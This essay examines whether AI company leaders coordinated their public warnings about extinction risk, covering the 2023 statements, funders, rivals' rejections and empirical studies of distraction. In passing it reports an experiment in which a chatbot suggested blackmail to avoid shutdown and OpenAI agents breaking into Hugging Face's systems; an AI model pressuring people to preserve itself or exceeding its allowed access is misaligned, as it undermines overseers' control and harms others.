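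Altman's endorsement was public and came after the essay, so he seems at least as likely to have been following its lead as carrying out a prior arrangement. Dossier also conflates an agreement to accept common limits on the companies' work, which Amodei openly proposed, with a prior agreement to frighten the public. People who were truly frightened would also have reason to want those limits. The large companies don't all want the same rules, either. The newsletter itself notes that Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others had warned Congress against blanket restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

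### Who accuses whom

| Critic | Accused | What the critic alleges | Did the companies plan it together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayser-Bril | AI executives in general | They use future risks to distract from present harms. | Perhaps, but he thinks it more likely that they each saw the story's power. |
| Bender and Hanna | Several corporate labs | Talk of extinction advertises the products and misdirects regulators. | They do not claim this. |
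| Thickstun | OpenAI | It has run one messaging campaign since GPT-2. | No. He describes a single-firm strategy. |
| Sacks | Anthropic | It spreads fear to obtain favourable regulation. | No. He describes a single-firm strategy. |
| Krishnan | AI safety groups | They use one state to make law for the whole country. | No. He alleges joint action by advocates. |
| Dossier | Amodei, Altman and their allies | They want a cartel protected by regulation. | Yes. |

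If Thickstun is right about OpenAI and Sacks is right about Anthropic, two competitors are each running a campaign for their own benefit. The public would hear much the same thing from both, but the accusations together don't establish a joint strategy.

Whether the companies all seem to say the same thing also depends on what counts as a warning. A July 2026 analysis in Hindustan Times describes a "drumbeat of caution" from Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. It argues that AI companies use such messages to signal to investors that the technology is world-changing and to present themselves as the only responsible people involved. Hassabis had asked for a watchdog for the most capable models because progress was outpacing anyone's understanding of it. Nadella had warned business customers that they pay for AI twice, once with money and again with the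 private knowledge they reveal to it. The analysis itself suggests that his remark helped Microsoft at the expense of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the other supposed participants. Since the remark was also about trade secrets, it is poor evidence of a common campaign about extinction.

### Who organised the 2023 statements

The two appeals of 2023 are the clearest cases of many people saying the same thing at once, and their organisers have publicly explained how they came about. The Future of Life Institute openly organised a publicity campaign for the March letter. According to its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts such as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and with the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories heard of the letter only when asked to sign it. The institute gave journalists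 the text under embargo, but it leaked onto social media early and pranksters added false names. A press release carried by PR Newswire (2023) invited reporters to a question-and-answer session.

*AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023) described the institute as "funded and advised by Elon Musk", who also signed the call for a pause. If Musk wanted to hold his rivals back, he would have been acting against OpenAI, not with it. Emad Mostaque signed too, but later that year he dismissed Altman's proposed licences as a moat, so at least one executive wanted the pause without the regulation that critics think it served.

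The institute did want the labs to coordinate. It believed they would like a pause but feared being overtaken, and that a public commitment by all of them would remove that pressure. Few people at the leading labs signed its March 2023 letter. If the companies already had an understanding about their public warnings, that would have been a convenient time to show it. However, the letter asked them to stop work, unlike the one in May, which asked nothing of them.

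The same small circle of people keeps turning up around these warnings. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning in Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated the May statement. He said that he began to worry about extinction after taking an online course in 2012, and that for most of his career researchers had treated the subject as taboo and feared for their jobs if they raised it. Krueger had studied under Bengio, who helped with the March letter. The Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* profiles him among researchers who work on existential safety. When employees of several labs published their own letter in July 2026, Fortune (2026) asked him to comment on it as the founder of a non-profit.

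Roose reported that the Center for AI Safety first showed the text to a few prominent experts. One was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google so that he could speak freely. The text then reached the labs, where some employees signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says the organisation checked signatures by email or personal contact, and notes that nobody in Meta's leadership had signed.

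Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, kept the statement short on purpose. He told Fortune (*Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, 2023) that the message gets lost in longer texts and that "people might object to small details". He told Roose that he had not wanted to dilute the message with "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". A sentence that proposes no policy can unite people who want different things. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, for example, said he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with this problem in time.

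All this weakens the argument from similarity and timing. The three chief executives used the same words on the same day because the Center had chosen the wording and the date, so both matches have the same explanation. The meetings and the blog post earlier in the month are better evidence of contact, but the meeting with Biden was about regulation, and OpenAI made its call for cooperation publicly.

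The organisers meant to change what people felt able to say. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says it should "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the severe risks seriously. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. A privately worried executive may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, but may speak once she sees that her competitors will too. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private.

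The companies could still have coordinated if an organiser passed promises to sign from one chief executive to another. The executives might just as well have seen Hinton's name already on the list and decided separately. Roose does not report who approached them or what they heard about one another. Those details matter more to the allegation than who wrote the sentence.

The statement's supporters immediately heard the objection that it served the AI companies' interests. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about existential risk), says openly that the Center hoped to move the subject into respectable discussion. One reader noted that the most common complaint elsewhere was that the labs were attempting regulatory capture. Another replied that most of the signatories were academics,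 who would gain nothing from it. A further comment was that professors could benefit too, because worrying about a distant catastrophe requires less of them than addressing a present harm that they contribute to and could fix.

### Donors, fellowships and paid creators

Over the past decade, wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The money created a supply of trained people who went to work in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Two of the most influential donors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic.

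Moskovitz's philanthropy, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), gave the Center for AI Safety about $5 million in 2022, the year before the extinction statement. That year it also set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

Open Philanthropy's links with the labs are older than Anthropic. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million, and its head at the time, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grant announcement disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and Paul Christiano, who were both OpenAI researchers. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, an unsigned site critical of the company, says the appointment looks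 like a public relations move.

Researchers who work on discrimination and other present harms have long resented this money. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects their complaints that the people who worry about extinction are better organised, recruit more students, place sympathisers in influential posts and have "hijacked" the public conversation. Some of those who worry about extinction dispute that their side is better funded. Bristow and colleagues also warn that these are stereotypes of two camps that overlap and disagree internally. Such disagreement would make it harder for a movement to carry out one hidden plan.

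More recently the donors' organisations have begun to fund digital media for a mass audience. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since it launched a digital media programme in 2025, and it plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced video makers for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they made dealt with AI's effects on society. ControlAI, a British non-profit, paid a popular creator to make a video that got 1.6 million views, while all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026 got just over 8,000 in total.

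Some of this material is sensational. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper, and it then reached 10 million views. Anthropic's safety research became frightening entertainment without the company having to commission it. Creators who accept sponsorship don't always agree with the sponsor, however. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to expect AI to kill everyone.

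Donors who pay for warnings about AI and own part of an AI company have a conflict of interest, and critics are right to mention it. It is less clear how that conflict would produce a joint strategy. Some of the groups they fund want an immediate halt to work on superintelligent AI, which would hurt investors in Anthropic. Political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse the "doomers" of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among those who blamed doomer rhetoric after somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. People at OpenAI therefore treat much of this movement as an opponent, and they would have little reason to do so if it were carrying out a plan they shared with Anthropic.

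Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised the company's safety practices, denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help the labs. But he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he saw "a real risk" of many advocates being too cosy with the companies and too slow to propose anything that would hurt the companies much. This is a more modest charge than running a joint campaign, and the jobs, grants and friendships make it easy to believe.

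### What the Frontier Model Forum does

The AI companies also have their own organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 to develop safety practices for the most capable models, support research and share what they learn with governments. That October it announced a research fund of more than $10 million from the companies and several philanthropic donors. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

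This is coordination in the full sense, and it gives the competitors a regular way to talk privately. But the Forum began two months after the extinction statement, so it can't have arranged it. Meta joined although none of its leaders had signed the statement, so membership evidently doesn't require a company to repeat the warning. The Forum also says it works on what models can do and how to test them. Two labs might need to tell each other that a model can find flaws in software without ever discussing what to say in public.

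### Does a shared network amount to a shared plan?

Advocates did coordinate in 2023. They wrote texts, approached signatories, chose release dates and gave their reasons. The allegation against the companies is that they planned a message together to sell products or win favourable rules. That would have required more than signing, such as asking for the campaign, paying for it, shaping the wording or agreeing how each would use it afterwards. In the *Noerr* case, for example, the railroads had hired the firm that wrote their propaganda. The May 2023 statement, by contrast, was a professor's idea, a non-profit released it, and the labs saw it only after several outside experts had.

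An executive could still have signed for commercial reasons. Altman had asked the Senate for regulation two weeks earlier, and a statement that put AI beside nuclear war made his request sound more urgent. He, Hassabis and Amodei could each have seen this advantage on their own. Their companies were also competing, which makes a joint plan somewhat less likely. Transformer's *The two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle* describes how, by March 2026, the two companies were fighting for public opinion as well as for investors, and Anthropic was presenting itself as the more moral one.

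Critics have a good reply to this, which is that people in a common network can coordinate without a secret meeting. The heads of the labs have shared employers, donors, advisers and in a few cases a house. They read the same essays and hire from the same fellowships. Each can guess what the others will say, and anyone who publicly dismissed the danger would disappoint friends and employees. Critics therefore think it is a mistake to demand minutes of a meeting as proof of coordination. Dossier makes a crude version of this argument when it describes a "mutually credentialed" set of people and companies.

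The reply explains why the warnings sound alike by pointing to a common source and shared belief. But people who absorb a belief from their teachers and friends usually hold it sincerely. Krueger was worried about extinction long before AI companies had chatbots to advertise. The more critics rely on the network to explain the message, the less they need a sales plan to explain it, and the harder it is to say that the speakers are only pretending.

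Those who see coordination can accept that the warnings are sincere and still argue that companies promote them for commercial reasons. CMSWire's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* allows that the people who predict catastrophe may have reached their conclusions in good faith, but argues that companies with plenty to gain made those people prominent. A lab can promote employees who express a fear well without inventing the fear or discussing it with a competitor. Kayser-Bril reaches a similar conclusion. He imagines AI executives agreeing on their strategy at a secret meeting in the spring of 2023, as the heads of tobacco companies did in a New York hotel in 1953, then says it is more likely that they simply "saw the power" of the story and pushed ahead.

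## The case that the companies merely share an interest

Kayser-Bril suggests that executives "saw the power" of the same story. If each of them did, they had no need to meet. Every frontier lab gains by sounding both powerful and responsible, because investors want a share of something enormous and large customers want a careful supplier. A warning about extinction suggests both qualities, so several labs could arrive at it separately and keep repeating it for as long as it worked.

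This account has to explain why warnings of danger would help sell AI when they help sell so few other products. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport imagines Ford warning in a glossy paper that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He thinks Anthropic did much the same in June 2026 with a report on AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control, and he calls the practice "doom trolling".

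An AI system would have to be extremely capable to escape human control, so a company that warns about this also implies that its product is powerful. Ford would never promote a truck by warning that it could catch fire, because that would only show that the truck was bad. The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026), an article on a marketing trade site, sums up the difference as "You cannot end civilization with a feature." It also argues that a company sounds more honest when it soberly describes its own product's dangers than when it boasts.

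### Bootleggers and Baptists

The best-known model of people who want the same rule for different reasons comes from the economist Bruce Yandle. In 1976 he joined a US government council that reviewed proposed regulations, and was surprised to find that people from the regulated industries sometimes feared he would get rid of costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Both groups gained without having to consult each other.

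Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle argued that lasting social regulation needs both groups. The Baptists give politicians a moral reason to act, and the bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on political support. He also pointed out that bootleggers care about a rule's details. They would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it, because a drinking ban would take away their customers.

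His example of the northern spotted owl shows how a company can exploit a cause without joining it. In the early 1990s, courts and regulators protected the owl by stopping logging on more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres to comply, but lumber prices rose so steeply that its quarterly profit went up 81%, to $86.6 million. It even employed biologists to look for owl habitat on land it did not own. The environmentalists were sincere, and the company's gains can be explained without any agreement between them.

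The events of May 2023 fit this model fairly well. Researchers such as Krueger, who had feared extinction for years, would be the Baptists, and labs that hoped for favourable rules would be the bootleggers. Yandle's point about details suggests that a lab that wants protection from competitors should support rules that burden them more than itself. Altman's proposal to license developers fits this description, but Clark defended rules with thresholds that exempt start-ups, which fit it less well.

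The model is hard to apply to people who belong to both groups. Yandle noticed this problem in the politics of climate change, where he saw bootleggers "in Baptist costumes". American corn growers, for example, defended their ethanol subsidy as a remedy for global warming. But a chief executive who owns shares in an AI company may also sincerely fear extinction. The model doesn't rule out coordination either. If bootleggers paid Baptists in return for a promise about what they would preach, the two would have an agreement. The grants that Anthropic's early investors made to safety groups can look like this from outside, although some of these donors were funding such work before Anthropic existed.

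### Critics who repeat the sales pitch

A company's claims can also spread through its critics. Vinsel (2021), in *You're Doing It Wrong*, described critics who accept a technology firm's inflated account of its product and then object to the consequences. Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, called this "criti-hype". Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects it to an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who says that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attracts investors with the overblown idea that his company can make people buy almost anything. Doctorow calls this supposed power a "mind-control ray". A critic who warns that Meta controls people's minds is repeating the claim that Zuckerberg uses to attract investors.

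Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the term "criti-hype" to talk of extinction. Harari's television story about GPT-4 and the hired worker is an example. He meant it as a warning, but he told the version in which the model had thought of everything itself, and he did so without OpenAI having to ask. Criti-hype therefore explains some of the similarity between what companies and their critics say, without assuming that the critics have any interest in the companies' success.

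The term fits only when a claim is exaggerated, and nobody can tell from the form of a warning whether it is. A critic's warning in 2025 that AI agents might break into another company's systems would have sounded like an advertisement for the agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Vinsel was also writing about critics, so his idea applies less to a company that makes both the claim and the criticism.

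### Do extinction stories distract people?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested one supposed benefit of the warnings, distraction from the harms AI already causes. Its three online experiments in 2024 had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

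Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that participants would react to the content rather than the writing. One group read five of these headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read five about present harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated AI's risks and benefits.

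The extinction headlines did alarm people. On a five-point scale, they raised the average rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. If they also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen compared with the control group. Mostly they rose a little:

| What people rated about present harms | February | May | June |
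|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How great their impact would be (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Testing 69 hypotheses will produce some striking results by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi also adjusted their figures for the number of tests. After the adjustment, only the first increase of 0.18 was clearly more than chance. The drop of 0.42, the only result that favours the critics, narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, and it did not reappear in June with a larger sample. People in the June experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

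This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction stops people worrying about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about Kayser-Bril's complaint, which concerned politicians and officials in 2023. The participants read a few headlines once, and they did not have to divide legislative time or a budget between different dangers.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, go through the distraction argument premise by premise. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is not from a neutral party. In their reconstruction, critics first claim that talk of extinction has four effects:

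1. It increases hype and investment.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets companies direct public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

The critics' other premise is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms if it has these effects. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

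Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase, and they offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT excited investors and frightened other people. They also point out that business executives were prominent in policy debates long before anyone discussed extinction from AI. Executives from tobacco and energy companies usually played risks down, so wealth and position explain their influence better than frightening stories do. Swoboda and colleagues concede that executives who push for self-regulation could well distract people from present harms.

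They are less convincing on the third effect. They point out that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called an image generator's biased output "unacceptable" and took the generator offline, and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. They infer that companies try to restrict discussion of harm rather than use extinction as a diversion. But a company could easily do both, by keeping quiet about the faults of its current product while talking freely about the dangers of a future one.

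On legislation, they note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. That evidence is now dated, because California has since enacted SB 53. They also reject the other premise, arguing that attention is not always fixed and that worry about extinction may lead people to consider other risks too. They accept that there are some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from training data might help with present harms but do nothing about extinction.

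They conclude that the claims about distraction are largely unsupported. That is fair, but the lack of support is not evidence that the claims are false, and nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without the extinction statement.

Warning of extinction may also be a poor way to win public support for regulation. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public engagement, because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and do not see how the threat involves them. They tested messages on 1,063 people and say the results support talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Several of them work for advocacy groups that want the public to mobilise. If they are right, the extinction warning of May 2023 suited a lab that wanted to look concerned without stirring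 up voters better than one that wanted voters to demand new laws.

None of these studies measured whether a warning makes anyone buy a product or invest in a company. The State of AI describes an "apocalypse premium", the extra value that a company gains by seeming dangerously powerful, but doesn't estimate its size. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The warnings evidently didn't ruin the business, but it is much harder to say whether they helped, because Anthropic was also selling software that programmers wanted. The premise that warnings are profitable will remain a plausible guess until someone tests it in an experiment, for example by offering purchasing managers the same product with and without a warning from its maker.

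### What the warnings cost

The share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in the year to March 2026, according to a Quinnipiac poll cited in The State of AI. A month later, after the petrol-bomb attack on his house, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" about AI. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* replied that he and his fellow chief executives had spent a decade escalating it. In 2015 Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, thinks the public has simply begun to believe such warnings.

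But much of the anger has other causes. A few days before the attack on Altman's house, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "no data centers". In November police arrested five people who had blocked an entrance at Anthropic's Manhattan offices. According to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, those protesters feared a financial crash.

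A lawsuit filed on 12 November 2026 is more directly connected to the warnings. Four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the non-profits want an order forbidding each company to develop or deploy anything more capable than its best current model. They object that the companies have not stopped, whereas the plaintiffs in the antitrust suit mentioned earlier object to an agreement to slow down.

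Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the nonprofit groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices and allege that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a harm to public health and enjoyment. They also say they have had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with harms from AI.

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants' own statements. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the suit points to Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". The suit also uses Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that things go "really, really badly" and Musk's warning of "civilisation destruction", both quoted in National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development*.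 The complaint cites Anthropic's statement to the securities regulator that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. The suit may well fail, but an executive who warns of extinction to appear responsible now risks supplying proof that the company knew of the danger and carried on.

Meta is also a defendant, although its chief executive rejects the talk of catastrophe, so keeping quiet did not protect it. The State of AI makes a similar observation about customers, who distrust every company that sells AI and not just the few that frightened them. If a lab keeps the credit for a responsible warning while the whole industry shares the damage, each lab may go on warning even when the industry would be better off if nobody did. A cartel of AI companies in that position would agree to give fewer warnings.

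In June 2026 The State of AI predicted that the companies would quietly drop the language of fear before they sold shares. It repeated Newport's second-hand claim, from unnamed sources, that investors had privately asked founders to stop terrifying their customers. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, supports the prediction only in part. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that 93 of the 335 pages covered risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The equivalent section in SpaceX's prospectus took up 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

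However, companies have to disclose risks to investors, so a high page count doesn't show that they want to frighten anyone. After reading the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thought that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and trying to sound like a normal company. Yet Amodei had published his call to slow down only weeks before the filing, so if Anthropic softened its language, it did so only for investors.

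The shared-interest account would predict roughly that, but careful lawyers would edit a sincere company's prospectus in the same way. The prospectus also treats the company's reputation for strong opinions as a business risk. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports its warning that disagreements over Anthropic's positions on political and social issues could hurt the company. Anthropic had already had one serious dispute with the government. The Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk in February, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*.

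### Why a benefit does not explain a message

Even if the companies gain more from the warnings than they lose in all these ways, it doesn't follow that they give the warnings for the sake of the gain. A weather forecaster who owns an umbrella shop profits whenever he predicts rain, but he may be predicting it only because he saw it on the radar.

In the early 1980s the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster criticised social scientists, particularly Marxists, for explaining institutions by the benefits they bring to a powerful group. He objected that a benefit comes after the behaviour it is supposed to explain, so it can explain that behaviour only if something connects it back. People may have foreseen the benefit and acted to get it, or the benefit may keep the behaviour going through feedback that nobody intended. Competition, for example, might provide this feedback by ruining firms that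 behave differently. Elster thought that social scientists usually assumed such feedback and rarely demonstrated it.

An executive might make a frightening statement about AI because she expects it to attract investors. Someone who alleges this needs evidence of what she was thinking, such as a memo or a discarded draft. The allegation can be true even if the statement attracts no investors. A company might also learn by repetition, if its publicity staff notice that alarming posts get more coverage and write more of them. The evidence for that would be a change in what the company publishes after the coverage. Comparing the dates of warnings with the dates of fundraising would be a related check.

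Feedback could also work through selection. Investors and talented recruits may prefer founders who believe they are building the most important and dangerous technology in history. Founders with more modest expectations would then raise less money and attract less notice. The remaining labs would be full of people who sincerely warn of extinction and whose warnings also help their business. Shared interest would explain why such people run the leading labs, but they would give the warnings because they share a belief in the danger. Testing this would require comparing the successful labs with those that failed or never grew, which critics cannot do if they study only the companies they have heard of.

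Newport condemns the companies whether or not they believe their warnings, so he doesn't need to find out which is true. If they do, he argues, they must stop at once and try to stop everyone else. If they don't, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich a few shareholders. His argument leaves out executives who believe the warnings, profit from them and think, perhaps conveniently, that somebody worse would build the technology if they stopped.

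### Rivals who reject the warnings

Several important AI companies refuse to frighten the public, which they presumably would do if every AI company gained from it. In August 2026 Zuckerberg wrote that there was something "inherently problematic" in the idea that only an extreme concentration of power could make AI safe. Swoboda and colleagues recount that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in 2024 that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of the more futuristic predictions. The chipmaker Nvidia also rejects the warnings, as does Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years.

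These refusals make an industry-wide agreement very unlikely. They aren't evidence against a narrower one among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, since a cartel doesn't need to include every firm. But they do weaken the simplest version of shared interest, in which danger is good publicity for anyone who sells AI. A better version allows for the companies' different commercial positions, which give those that dismiss the danger an interest in doing so, just as others have an interest in warning of it. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the labs and would lose sales if they slowed down. Meta has released models that anyone can download, and rules that treat powerful models as weapons would threaten that practice.

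This version explains more, but it is hard to disprove, because a clever critic can find some advantage to a company in any statement it makes. One way to test it is to compare companies in similar positions. Google and Meta both earn most of their money from advertising and both build frontier models. The head of Google's AI laboratory signed the extinction statement, and nobody in Meta's leadership did. Meta's downloadable models explain part of the difference, but the people in charge of AI research at the two companies also disagreed about where it was going. LeCun kept his opinion after he left Meta, which suggests that it did not come from his employer's interests, although he then started a company that is developing an alternative to his rivals' language models.

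In April 2026 one signatory, Altman, accused another, Anthropic, of "fear-based marketing" over Claude Mythos Preview. The same month, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and on the idea that a small elite should control AI. "Our positive message will win over time," she wrote, according to Platformer. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called this a caricature.

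Altman and Dresser complained because Anthropic had given a warning. If the two companies had an understanding about warnings, one would expect OpenAI to complain when Anthropic failed to give one. Cartel members do quarrel, but usually over their shares, whereas Altman attacked the warnings themselves, which this cartel would have existed to produce. He also gave journalists a phrase they could use to dismiss OpenAI's next warning. This is strong evidence against an agreement in force in April 2026, but weaker evidence against one in May 2023, because an earlier understanding could have collapsed as the companies became fiercer competitors.

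The quarrel is easier to explain if each company was pursuing its own interests. In April Anthropic had the frightening model, and its latest reported annualised revenue, $30 billion, had passed OpenAI's $25 billion, so OpenAI had an obvious reason to belittle the announcement. Dresser's memo also suggests that she, a senior executive whose job was to bring in revenue, thought fear was the weaker sales pitch, though she may have been rallying her staff against a pitch that was working.

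By September, Altman was endorsing Amodei's call to slow down, and OpenAI was holding back a model after poor results in safety tests. A critic can say that OpenAI's interest had changed once it had a dangerous product too, while Altman's defenders can say that he had learned something from the break-in at Hugging Face in the meantime.

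## The case that the warnings are sincere

The heads of the labs may give similar warnings because they believe them and learned them from the same books and people. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how a machine much cleverer than people might escape their control. Musk recommended it on Twitter that summer. Altman praised it on his blog the following February, and in his next post on the subject he thanked Amodei, among others, for reading drafts. All of this happened before OpenAI existed. People who had read the same book and commented on one another's drafts could easily sound alike ten years later without coordinating.

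### Alexander's three arguments

On 15 October 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to critics who see the warnings as a conspiracy to boost the companies' shares. He called their stories "clearly false" and gave three reasons:

1. Experts with no ties to the big AI companies are just as worried as experts who have them.
2. The companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.
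3. If the plots were real, they would be "incredibly dumb".

If outsiders share the fear, the companies did not invent it to sell their products. If the leaders held it before they had anything to sell, they did not adopt it to increase sales. And if spreading it does a company more harm than good, a company that cared only about profit would keep quiet. Other defenders of the labs add that employees keep resigning over the danger, and that the companies don't sound most alarmed when they are raising money.

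Alexander is answering a charge of cynicism, though, and all three premises could be true of labs that had agreed on every word.

### What the founders said before they had companies

Amodei was discussing the danger by October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. Alexander links to a 62-page debate about strategy between Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for years, and several others. Amodei had no company to promote, so he presumably joined such a long debate because the subject interested him, though the debate doesn't show how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

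A year later Musk said that "we are summoning the demon" with AI, called it "our biggest existential threat" and leaned towards regulatory oversight. Alexander's claim that Musk had no business ventures in AI at the time is not quite right. Musk had told CNBC that June that he had invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, to keep an eye on the field. But Google had already bought DeepMind, and regulation was more likely to hinder Vicarious than to help it, so these investments barely weaken the argument.

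Altman was running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, when he warned about superhuman machine intelligence in February 2015. He also asked governments to regulate it, and hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Ten months later he started OpenAI, which he presumably counted among the good guys. His request for regulation therefore came before the company that critics say it was meant to protect. It may still have been self-interested if he already had a lab in mind.

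Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, has the clearest early record of concern at the company. He discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines at the end of his 2008 doctoral thesis. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky started, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". By then he had a company, and two of its early investors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, also gave money to people who worried about AI. Alarm may have appealed to them even though DeepMind had nothing to sell. Hassabis left less of a record from those years, so the argument from timing is weaker in his case.

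| Speaker | Position at the time | What he might have gained from a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2008 | Doctoral student | Notice from the few people who cared about the subject |
| Amodei, 2013 | Outside the technology industry | Nothing obvious |
| Musk, 2014 | Head of Tesla and SpaceX, with small AI investments | Publicity |
| Altman, February 2015 | Head of Y Combinator | A reputation that could help him recruit for a future lab |
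| Amodei, 2017 | OpenAI employee on its safety team | A larger team and budget |

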